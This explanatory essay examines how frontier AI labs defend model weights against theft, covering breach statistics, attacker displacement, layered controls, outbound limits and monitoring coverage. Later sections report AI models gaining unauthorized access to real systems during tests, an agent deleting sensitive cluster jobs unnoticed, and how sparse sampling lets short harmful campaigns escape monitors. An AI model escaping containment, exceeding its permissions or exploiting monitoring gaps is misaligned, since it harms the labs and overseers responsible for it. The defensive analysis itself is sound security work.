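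By the time a company discovers an espionage case, it may be too late to learn how the intrusion began. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program for controlling a victim's systems, lasted 393 days on average. Companies that keep logs for 90 days could not trace how such intrusions began, so those cases are missing from Mandiant's percentages. The intruders often placed BRICKSTORM on network appliances that can't run ordinary detection software. If the missing cases mostly began with flaws in such appliances, the true share of intrusions that begin with flaws in a company's own code is even smaller than the figures suggest. But cases involving patient insiders could also be missing, and the data don't show which kind is more common.

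The figures are also old by AI standards. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), notes that the data predate the latest frontier models. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Neither report covers the PHP emergency, the LiteLLM attacks or the wave of break-ins at hosting companies in October 2026.

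Verizon's report includes some evidence of how attackers were beginning to use AI. Anthropic supplied data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques these users sought help with for getting into a system, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Phishing's share of actual breaches had hardly changed, so the help may not have made phishing much more successful against companies. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users as a high or critical risk, and most of what the users asked for was available in existing hacking tools. The data come from one company's models and cover only people it caught.

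If stronger models help attackers exploit more flaws, the 31% will rise, and audits will prevent a larger share of breaches. At 50%, for example, perfect audits of victims' own code would prevent 2.5% of breaches if the own-code share were 5%, and 10% if it were 20%, which is still a small part of the total. The own-code share could also change, because models make it easier to attack software that only one company uses.

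Verizon advises organisations to start from the industry figures and adjust them using their own evidence, such as past incidents and the results of test attacks. A lab could record the first step of every real intrusion and every successful test and, if that step exploited a flaw, who wrote the code. Tests reflect what the testers were allowed to try, so the lab should record them separately from real attacks. Collecting enough cases for a precise estimate will take time. If four out of 40 exploited flaws were in the lab's own code, the best estimate of the own-code share would be 10%, but anything from about 3% to 24% would be plausible.

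## Whether attackers move to other routes when code gets harder to attack

An attacker blocked by a code audit may try another route, such as calling the help desk. This is called displacement. If it raises attempts on other routes, auditing code helps less than the share of past breaches that exploited code flaws suggests.

Let *B* be the share of breaches that an audit would prevent if nobody switched, *m* the share of blocked attackers who try another route, and *w* the share of those who get in. The audit then prevents

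*B* × (1 − *m* × *w*)

Suppose *B* is 6.2%, one of the earlier estimates for perfect audits of victims' own code. If half the blocked attackers switched and half of those succeeded, the figure would fall to about 4.7%. The benefit would disappear only if every blocked attacker switched and succeeded.

A route's share of breaches can rise without any attacker switching to it, so a change in percentages doesn't prove displacement. Suppose a group of companies suffers 100 breaches a year, 30 through flaws in their own code and 11 through phone calls. If audits prevent all 30 and no attacker switches routes, the share through phone calls still rises from 11% to 16%, because the total falls to 70. Evidence of displacement has to include a rise in the number of attempts through other routes, and some reason to think it happened because code got harder to attack.

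### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010), who study the economics of security, describe the contest between attacker and defender as an "iterated weakest link". In each round, the defender decides which of several routes to protect. The attacker knows what every attack costs and chooses the cheapest, if it is profitable. The defender knows the price of each defense but can only estimate the cost of each attack, so it may protect the wrong route. The next attack reveals the mistake, the defender protects the route that was attacked, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest one.

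For example, a lab might have three routes in and 100 possible attackers. Fifty of the attackers would gain $50,000 from a break-in, 30 would gain $80,000, and 20 would gain $1 million. The costs are invented.

| What the lab has done | Cost of attacking its code | Cost by way of the help desk | Cost by way of a supplier's token | Attackers still trying | Route they use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
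| Nothing | $40,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | 100 | Code |
| Audited its code | $200,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | 50 | Help desk |
| Also made resets stricter | $200,000 | $150,000 | $90,000 | 20 | Supplier's token |
| Also restricted tokens | $200,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 20 | Help desk |

Displacement after the audit is partial. The 50 attackers with the least to gain give up because every remaining route would cost them more than they would gain, and the other 50 start calling the help desk. If all 100 had stood to gain only $50,000, there would have been no displacement. Displacement is complete in the last row, where all 20 remaining attackers go back to the help desk. The lab has made their attack almost four times as expensive as at the start, but it would have to raise all three costs above $1 million to stop them.

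A real lab doesn't know how hard each route is for attackers. If it wrongly believed that tokens were an easier route than the help desk, it would restrict tokens first, then discover its mistake when attackers called the help desk.

Böhme and Moore calculated how much a defender should protect in advance, using 25 threats. The cheapest threat cost the attacker about $15,000, and each further one cost about $1,000 more than the last. Each successful attack cost the defender $25,000.

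| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses if the defender must choose once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defenses if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A moderately uncertain defender who can add defenses later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks, but the return on its security spending rises from 31% to 53% because it wastes less on defending routes that attackers wouldn't have used. A very uncertain defender who has to choose once protects nothing, because it can't tell where the money would help.

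Waiting for attacks is a poor strategy for protecting model weights. In Böhme and Moore's calculations, an attack costs the defender 2.5% of an asset worth $1 million, and the defender can try again in the next round, but a lab can't recover stolen weights. They also count only the defender's own losses, whereas much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. A lab should therefore try to learn its weak points from test attacks and failed attempts.

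A thorough code audit can make attacks harder and also give a lab a better idea of whether code is still its weakest route. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done during software development, and treats that work as both reducing the defender's uncertainty about flaws and raising the attacker's costs.

The model assumes that attackers move to other routes, because its attacker knows every cost and switches immediately. Whether real attackers behave this way is an empirical question.

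### Cases in which attackers changed methods

Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, as SecurityWeek notes, while voice phishing rose to 11%. Kutscher credits better automated controls for the fall and says attackers "pivoted" to the telephone. This explanation is plausible because automated filters are much less effective against a live conversation.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look. The starting year was unusual, since phishing had accounted for only 12% of cases in 2021, according to Google Cloud's *Mandiant Unveils M-Trends 2023 Report* (2023). The announcements for 2021 to 2023 also give a single figure for phishing each year. If those figures included telephone calls, the comparable total for 2025 is 17%, the same as Google Cloud reported for 2023. Attackers would then be deceiving people as often as in 2023, but by different methods.

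It is also unclear whether the same attackers switched from email to the telephone. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes two groups behind prominent telephone campaigns in 2025, one of which had already been calling help desks before then. A few successful groups of callers could raise the percentage even if no email phishers switched.

In 2023 phishing fell from 22% to 17% of cases and exploited flaws rose from 32% to 38%, though exploited flaws were back at 32% by 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation on the Rise as Attackers Ditch Phishing* attributes the 2023 shift partly to better email filters. The same explanation has been given for a move towards the telephone in another year, so it doesn't help a lab predict where attackers will go next.

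Payment cards are a clearer case. When British banks replaced signatures with a chip and PIN, fraud in shops fell, but Böhme and Moore report that fraud rose steeply at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present. The rise at foreign cash machines is easy to link to the new cards, because criminals kept cloning British cards and withdrew the money abroad, at machines that didn't check the chip. The rise in online fraud is harder to interpret, since online shopping was growing quickly anyway. The banks had expected some of this shift but underestimated how fast it would happen.

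The best evidence comes from Microsoft's decision to block macros, small programs inside Office documents that criminals used to install malware. Microsoft announced the change in two stages, in October 2021 and February 2022. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, campaigns using shortcut files or container files, which hold other files, rose by nearly 175%. At least ten groups that Proofpoint was already tracking began using shortcut files after February.

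Attackers used container files because Microsoft's block on macros depended on a mark that Windows puts on downloaded files, and files inside a container didn't get the mark. Microsoft fixed this for one common type of container in November 2022. Soon afterwards attackers began to use that type less and turned to OneNote files, according to CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that macros featured in almost 700 campaigns of one type alone in 2021 but had nearly vanished from the data by 2023.

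Attackers therefore changed methods after two separate defensive changes, and some of the groups were the same before and after, so the defenses very likely caused the shift. But the attackers only had to change the attachment. They still emailed the same kind of victim and hoped for a click. Moving from exploiting software flaws to making telephone calls would require different skills. Also, Proofpoint counted campaigns, so its figures don't show whether the new attachments worked as well as the old ones.

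Even specialists found it hard to predict which method attackers would use next. Proofpoint's researchers first thought attackers might favour Excel add-ins, but use of the add-ins rose only slightly.

### Evidence against displacement

The share of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31% in Verizon's latest report, which is evidence against the idea that attackers have already moved from code to easier routes. It is weak evidence of what they would do if code became harder to attack, because in 2025 code probably became easier to attack, and attackers had little reason to look for another route. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) says that the researchers attribute the rise mainly to companies falling behind with patches. Help Net Security adds that in 2018 attackers exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch was released, and that by 2025 the average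 was about seven days before the patch.

Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, according to a guide from the US Justice Department's community policing office (the COPS Office). Each evaluation could check for several kinds of displacement, such as crime moving to another street or another time of day. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of these checks, and in 27% they found a fall in crime that the project had not targeted. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the crime that moved was usually less than the crime prevented.

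The COPS Office guide describes a case similar to the British card case but with a different outcome. New identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no rise in other crimes that the fraudsters might have taken up. Perhaps this is because British criminals could keep using cloned cards, whereas the Swedish ones would have had to learn something new. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) likewise conclude in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* that displacement is "far from inevitable", though their review concerns movement between places.

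These studies are better evidence about cause than breach reports are, because many compare the same places before and after a project and some include a similar place without one. The percentages are still rough. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, warns against treating the numbers as absolute. Offenders may also have moved to places where the researchers had no data.

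The overall figures are also less relevant to a lab than the figures for changes of method, which only 49 of the 572 checks looked for. Eleven of those 49 found displacement (22%) and six found a wider benefit (12%). These numbers are small, but the reassuring overall result comes largely from studies of whether crime moves to another place.

The COPS Office says offenders often don't switch because they know only a few methods, learning another takes time, and the new crime may not be worth the effort. It adds that highly motivated offenders are more likely to switch than casual ones.

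### Why a frontier lab should expect more displacement

A criminal who wants money can choose another victim. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, argue that a well-protected organisation can deter such attackers by showing how well protected it is, because they prefer easier targets. A lab that is known to audit its code may therefore deter some criminals altogether, including a few who would have used other routes. This benefits the lab, though the criminals may attack another company instead.

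A state that wants a frontier model has only a few labs to choose from, and if it wants one lab's research, it has no other target. It also has every characteristic that the COPS Office associates with switching. Its motivation is high, its agencies already employ hackers and spies, and an audit leaves it plenty of other routes, including 29 of RAND's 38 attack vectors. In the three-route example, such a state is like the attackers who stand to gain $1 million, except that it stands to gain far more. The audit probably won't make the state give up, but it may delay the state or force it to take more risks, since a bribed employee can confess and a caller can be recorded.

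An attacker may try another flaw before giving up on code altogether. Help Net Security describes an espionage group that exploited two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months. If an audit finds only some of a program's flaws, the smallest change an attacker can make is to switch to one the audit missed.

Criminals can also change routes without learning new skills. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed the access to another, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that such earlier break-ins were the most common starting point for ransomware, at 30% of cases. A gang that used to rely on software flaws can instead get its access from people who specialise in deceiving staff by telephone. Needing new skills is one of the main reasons burglars and street dealers often don't switch,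 and it matters less for these gangs.

AI makes it easier for attackers to switch routes. A model wrote the exploit for Hacktron's researchers, and a model can also help a programmer write a convincing message in a foreign language. Help Net Security reports that states and criminals already use language models to build a relationship with a target before asking for anything. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier forecasts that attackers will turn to users and credentials as software improves.

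Cheaper deception could increase attacks on people even if code got no harder to attack. Suppose AI cut the cost of the help-desk route in the example from $60,000 to $30,000. All 100 attackers would then call the help desk whether or not the lab had audited its code. The audit would prevent none of these attacks, and someone who saw the calls increase after it might wrongly attribute the increase to displacement.

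### How to watch for displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends counting incidents before and after a change in three kinds of place: where the change happened, where offenders might go instead, and somewhere similar that neither the change nor the offenders' response would affect. A lab can make the same comparison across attack routes, counting attempts as well as successful break-ins.

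| Route | Attempts to count |
|---|---|
| The lab's own code | Attacks that look for flaws specific to the lab's software |
| Help desk | Requests for a reset that the real employee did not make |
| Stolen credentials | Valid passwords or sessions used by someone other than their owner |
| Suppliers | Suppliers' tokens used from an unfamiliar place or to read unusual data |
| Packages | Malicious versions that the lab blocked or installed |

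The lab should count automated scans of the whole internet separately, because they would far outnumber other attempts and provide no information about attackers who have chosen the lab. It should also count a series of related attempts as one campaign, and check whether a single group accounts for most of a change. For example, Proofpoint found that one large criminal group caused a temporary rise in one type of macro attack in March 2022, while the general trend was downward.

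A reasonable period would run from a year before the audit to at least a year after it. Attackers can't see that a lab has audited its code, so they may keep attacking the code for months before they decide it isn't worth the effort. Espionage often stays hidden for months too, so the lab should record each attempt under the date it happened, even if it was discovered much later. The lab also has to keep its detection methods the same or count separately what a new method finds. Otherwise, a new system for spotting fraudulent calls would make it look as if those calls had increased.

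The comparison is the hardest part. Several similar companies could share their counts, though any that the lab's attackers are likely to turn to would be a poor choice. Suppose campaigns against the lab's code fall from 40 to 20 a year while they stay level elsewhere, and fraudulent help-desk requests to the lab rise from 30 to 48. If such requests rose by 30% at the other companies, the lab would have expected 39 without any displacement. The extra nine equal 45% of the campaigns that disappeared. With numbers this small, chance could easily produce a difference of nine, so the lab would need more years of data or results from other labs that had also audited their code. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C* describes a similar calculation, the weighted displacement quotient, which compares changes in the protected area, the area where crime might move and a control area.

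The claim that attackers move to other routes would be wrong for the attackers in these records if campaigns against the audited code fell well below the comparison group's level, attempts on every other route stayed in line with that group's, and the counts were large enough to reveal a shift. If attempts to get in through people rose equally in both groups, deception having become easier would be a better explanation than attackers moving away from code.

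Records of this kind are least reliable for state attackers, whose attempts the lab may never notice. To imitate them, the lab can hire skilled testers before the audit, give them a fixed budget and let them choose any route. After the audit, it repeats the exercise with a comparable team, and it records which route each team took and what it spent. If the second team reaches the same files through the help desk for about the same money, the audit has done little to stop an attacker who is willing to switch routes.

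## Whether defenders need to cover every route

Attackers can change routes, and no lab can protect every route equally well. Some security specialists expect AI to remove most flaws from code, which would close one of attackers' main routes. Others argue that a single neglected route can undo all of a lab's other security work. Another argument is that a lab can leave some routes weak if it can stop or notice an intruder further in.

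### The argument that flaws will run out

Bobby Holley of Mozilla bases his optimism on the cost of finding flaws. For years, Firefox's developers did not expect to remove every exploitable flaw. They tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford one, and even they would hesitate to waste it. Attackers had an advantage because experts could find flaws that automated tools missed. An attacker could spend months of an expert's time finding one such flaw, while Mozilla had to find them all. If a model can cheaply find everything an expert can, that advantage shrinks.

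Holley adds that the model has found nothing a top human researcher couldn't have found. He infers that software designed for people to understand doesn't contain an endless supply of flaws that people couldn't find, and concludes that "the defects are finite". He warns, however, that AI-written code may become too complex for people to follow, and that its flaws may then multiply as fast as models find them.

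In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

The number of flaws can be finite and still stay well above zero, because new code brings new flaws. Suppose developers add 20 flaws a month, and audits remove a quarter of the flaws present each month. The total settles at about 80 (20 / 0.25). If audits removed half, it would settle at about 40. This may partly explain why auditors were still finding flaws in Firefox months after the first large batch.

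For code that a lab writes and runs on its own servers, Schneier's condition is easy to meet and Holley's argument is strong. But Holley is writing about a browser, where the software is most of what an attacker can reach, so his argument doesn't apply to attacks through a help desk or a supplier's stolen token.

### The argument that one opening is enough

Holley grants that attackers "only need to find one chink in the armor". Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its public safety goals, describes security more broadly as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and concludes that the company has to get many small things right.

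This argument is most convincing when the attacker wants one particular lab's weights and has time to compare routes. Such an attacker can call the help desk, however well the lab has audited its code.

Anthropic doesn't take the argument to its literal conclusion, that work on any other route is wasted until the weakest one improves. Its goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines it runs directly, because it is building more of its own infrastructure. A lab that grows this fast keeps adding routes, so it may never cover them all.

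### The argument that an intruder has to pass every step

An intruder who gets into a lab's systems usually still has to find where the lab stores the model weights, get read access to them, and copy a very large file out of the network. The lab can prevent the theft at any of these steps.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, which covered an attacker's first entry, movement between systems and removal of the weights. In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic recommended basic controls that help "without depending on any single patch landing in time", such as safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs.

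OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI recommends giving each security objective several overlapping, independent controls that cover prevention, detection and mitigation, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once.

One case at Anthropic partly supports this approach. In April 2026, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. They had access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This may be the same episode as the forum group's use of the model, though the accounts of how people got in differ. The contractors got no weights or customer data and didn't reach the company's core networks, so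 the later barriers held. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had apparently missed two weeks of unauthorized use.

The July intrusion at OpenAI is less encouraging. Hacktron's researchers got through one step after another, and OpenAI is not known to have noticed the intrusion before they reported it.

AI also makes the later steps easier for attackers. In a threat intelligence report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) writes that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. A control that worked because searching a large network took weeks of skilled labour may therefore stop fewer attackers now.

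### Closing one route out of five

Some simple arithmetic shows where these arguments differ. The figures are illustrations, not estimates for any lab. Suppose there are five routes to the weights, each with a 5% chance of a successful theft in a year, and success on one has no effect on the others. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

The last column makes the opposite assumption, that the attacker always finds the easiest route and uses only that one.

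| Routes to the weights | Yearly chance of theft if attackers try every route | If they always use the easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 5% | 22.6% | 5% |
| The same, with one closed | 18.5% | 5% |
| One at 20% and four at 5% | 34.8% | 20% |
| The same, with one of the 5% routes closed | 31.4% | 20% |
| The same, with the 20% route closed | 18.5% | 5% |
| Five at 5%, all behind a barrier that stops nine thefts in ten | 2.5% | 0.5% |

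Closing a typical route removes about four percentage points at best, while closing the worst one removes about 16 and is the only closure that helps under both assumptions. Code auditing therefore helps most when a lab's own code is its worst route. If the code is already fairly secure, auditing it may achieve almost nothing.

Real attackers fall somewhere between the two columns. They don't know in advance which route is easiest, but they can test several and concentrate on the one that looks promising.

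A barrier behind every route reduces the risk of theft far more than closing any one route. Closing four of the five routes would still leave a 5% chance of theft, twice as high as with the barrier. Even a barrier that failed half the time would lower the risk to 11.9%, compared with 14.3% for closing two routes. This is the best reason to think that a lab doesn't have to cover every route, but it holds only if an intruder can't get around the barrier.

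### Barriers that fail together

Suppose an intruder has to get past two barriers, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. If every failure has the same cause, both fail 10% of the time, and the second barrier adds no protection.

For example, a lab might require two people to approve any copying of weights and restrict which accounts can read the storage. If both controls rely on the same login system, an intruder who takes over that system can pose as both approvers and as an account with access. The next table shows how quickly the benefit disappears when some failures share a cause.

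| Share of each barrier's failures that have a common cause | Chance that two barriers both fail | Chance that three all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

A long list of controls can give a false impression of safety. When half the failures have a common cause, a third barrier of the same kind reduces the risk only from 5.3% to 5.0%. Moving one of the first two barriers to a separate login system would reduce the risk much more and might cost less.

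The lab can check for shared causes of failure by listing which accounts and machines could switch off each control. If one administrator's account could switch off most of them, they are close to being a single control. The lab can then authorize testers to use that account and find out what still keeps them from the weights.

### Limits on outbound data

Limiting how fast data can leave the weight storage comes close to covering every route, because an intruder who got in through a flaw, a stolen login or a poisoned package still has to move the file out. Network equipment at the edge of the protected systems measures the traffic, restricts it to approved destinations and caps the total. If the volume looks unusual, the equipment blocks the transfer and alerts someone.

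In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary. It expected eventually to set them so low that even an intruder who had seriously compromised its other systems would struggle to remove the model weights before the company noticed. By August 2026 its computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under such a rule, engineers have to make an exception for each legitimate flow of data, so the lab learns what normally leaves. Anthropic had already noticed this benefit in 2025, when it had to find out how data left its systems in order to set the limits.

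If the weights contain *S* bits and an intruder can send out *r* bits a second, copying them takes *S*/*r* seconds, and the lab has to notice before then. For a one-terabyte file to take longer than the 122 days that Mandiant's median espionage case went undetected, the lab would have to limit the outgoing rate to less than about 0.76 megabits a second. An intruder willing to accept a slightly worse model could store each number less precisely and shrink the file to perhaps a quarter of its size, which would lower the required limit to about 0.19 megabits a second.

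Such limits are practical for storage but not for the machines that answer customers. If 100,000 people each receive 200 bytes of text a second, the replies amount to a terabyte about every 14 hours. An intruder who could replace those replies with pieces of the weights could send out the whole file without increasing traffic. In October, Anthropic reported a working prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Its stated purpose is to protect the integrity of the outputs, but it should also make it harder to disguise weights as replies.

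Outbound limits don't stop someone who carries a disk out of the building. They also don't stop someone who misuses a model without copying it out, which is all the contractors needed to do in April.

### Isolation and detection

Isolation reduces what an intruder can reach after first getting in. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort because it had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old shared services. These changes make an intruder's later steps harder, whichever route they used to get in.

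An isolated network, with no internet connection, would go further. In May, Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow people down, and it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into comparable physical security.

Isolation can also fail because of one wrong setting. In incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. A misconfiguration had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of that environment, when it needed several. It has since added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run.

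Detection gives a lab another chance only where activity is monitored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company report of that name, says that Anthropic checked only part of its internal AI traffic afterwards for harmful behaviour. It checked all traffic in some agent systems, 0.2% of some other traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of the rest. The company said at the end of August that it had expanded this monitoring to most internal use of agents.

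Sampling can catch long campaigns but is likely to miss short ones. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful actions is sampled is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is 18% for 100 actions and 86% for 1,000. The monitor must then also recognise the sampled action as harmful. An attacker with a specific goal may need far fewer than 100 actions.

The same commentary describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who had started it, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Someone who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so a lab can't count on noticing a theft by its effects.

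### What labs say about their own readiness

Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its defenses. Its current security standard is meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. According to the commentary, the August report excludes states that use new chains of zero-days, as well as sophisticated insiders, and says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. This agrees with RAND's more cautious expectations, but Anthropic is judging its competitors as well as itself, and outsiders can't check the claim.

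The report lists ten controls that protect the weights, including outbound limits, two-person approval, hardware keys, a rule that only approved programs may run, and hourly logins for people with powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. That is reasonable, since the caveats would help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't tell how many of the controls are independent or how well they work.

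Anthropic also gives reasons to expect the problem to get harder. It is adding computers at suppliers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defenses. As Anthropic makes its models harder to imitate through ordinary use, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

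Some critics doubt that the company meets even its present standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that "corporate espionage teams" would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all supply Anthropic with services. If their staff could reach the machines that hold the weights, the commitment to stop such teams would be much harder to keep than one to stop outside criminals.

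In November 2026 the company acted on some of these concerns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing models to safety work.

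*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Johnson does not distinguish this delay from a separate pause in releasing models, which Anthropic made to improve its filters against misuse. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus mentions a delay of more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is probably the same six-week delay.

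A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't rule that out. But a company that delays its main product partly for security is admitting that its current protection isn't good enough for what it plans to build.

### How to choose the next measure

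A lab can't secure every route at once, so it should first rank routes by what an attacker could reach through them. A forum that accepts staff logins belongs near the top, as OpenAI learned, while a public website that gives access to nothing else belongs near the bottom, even if people attack it daily. Among routes that give similar access, the lab can rank by the chance of a successful attack, using its own incidents, test attacks and breach statistics. These estimates will be rough, so it should record a range for each.

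The next step is to compare measures by how much risk each removes for its cost. Suppose a lab estimates the yearly chance of losing its weights at 3% through its own code, 4% through packages, 5% through suppliers, 8% through the help desk and 1% through firmware. The overall chance is 19.4% if attackers try every route, or 8% if they always use the easiest. The lab has three measures to choose from, and again the numbers are only an illustration.

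| Measure | Cost | Assumed effect | Points removed if attackers try every route | Points removed if they use the easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More code auditing | 2 engineer-years | Own code falls from 3% to 1.5% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Stricter login resets | 2 engineer-years | Help desk falls from 8% to 2% | 5.3 | 3 |
| Outbound limits | 6 engineer-years | Every route falls by half | 9.3 | 4 |

Stricter resets remove the most risk per engineer-year under both assumptions, so the lab should fund them first. It then has to recalculate, because each measure changes the value of the others. With stricter resets in place, outbound limits would remove another 6.9 points if attackers try every route, and they still remove more risk per engineer-year than auditing. Once both measures are in place, more auditing would remove only 0.7 points.

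The order depends on the starting point. If this lab had never audited its code and put that route at 20%, an audit that halved the figure would come first under both assumptions. If the two assumptions lead to different orders, the lab can pay for test attacks to find out which is more accurate before it spends the larger sum.

Finally, the lab should state the risk that remains. Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", which is easy to forget when a security team reports only its completed work. After stricter resets and outbound limits, the lab in the example would still have a 7.3% chance of losing its weights each year, or about 31% over five years if nothing changed. If all its estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the yearly figure could be from about 4% to 14%. In its statement, the lab should give that range, name the attackers it doesn't expect to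 stop and list any route that nobody is responsible for. Someone with the authority to spend more money or postpone a training run should sign the statement, and the lab should revise it whenever a new model makes the weights more valuable or attacks cheaper.
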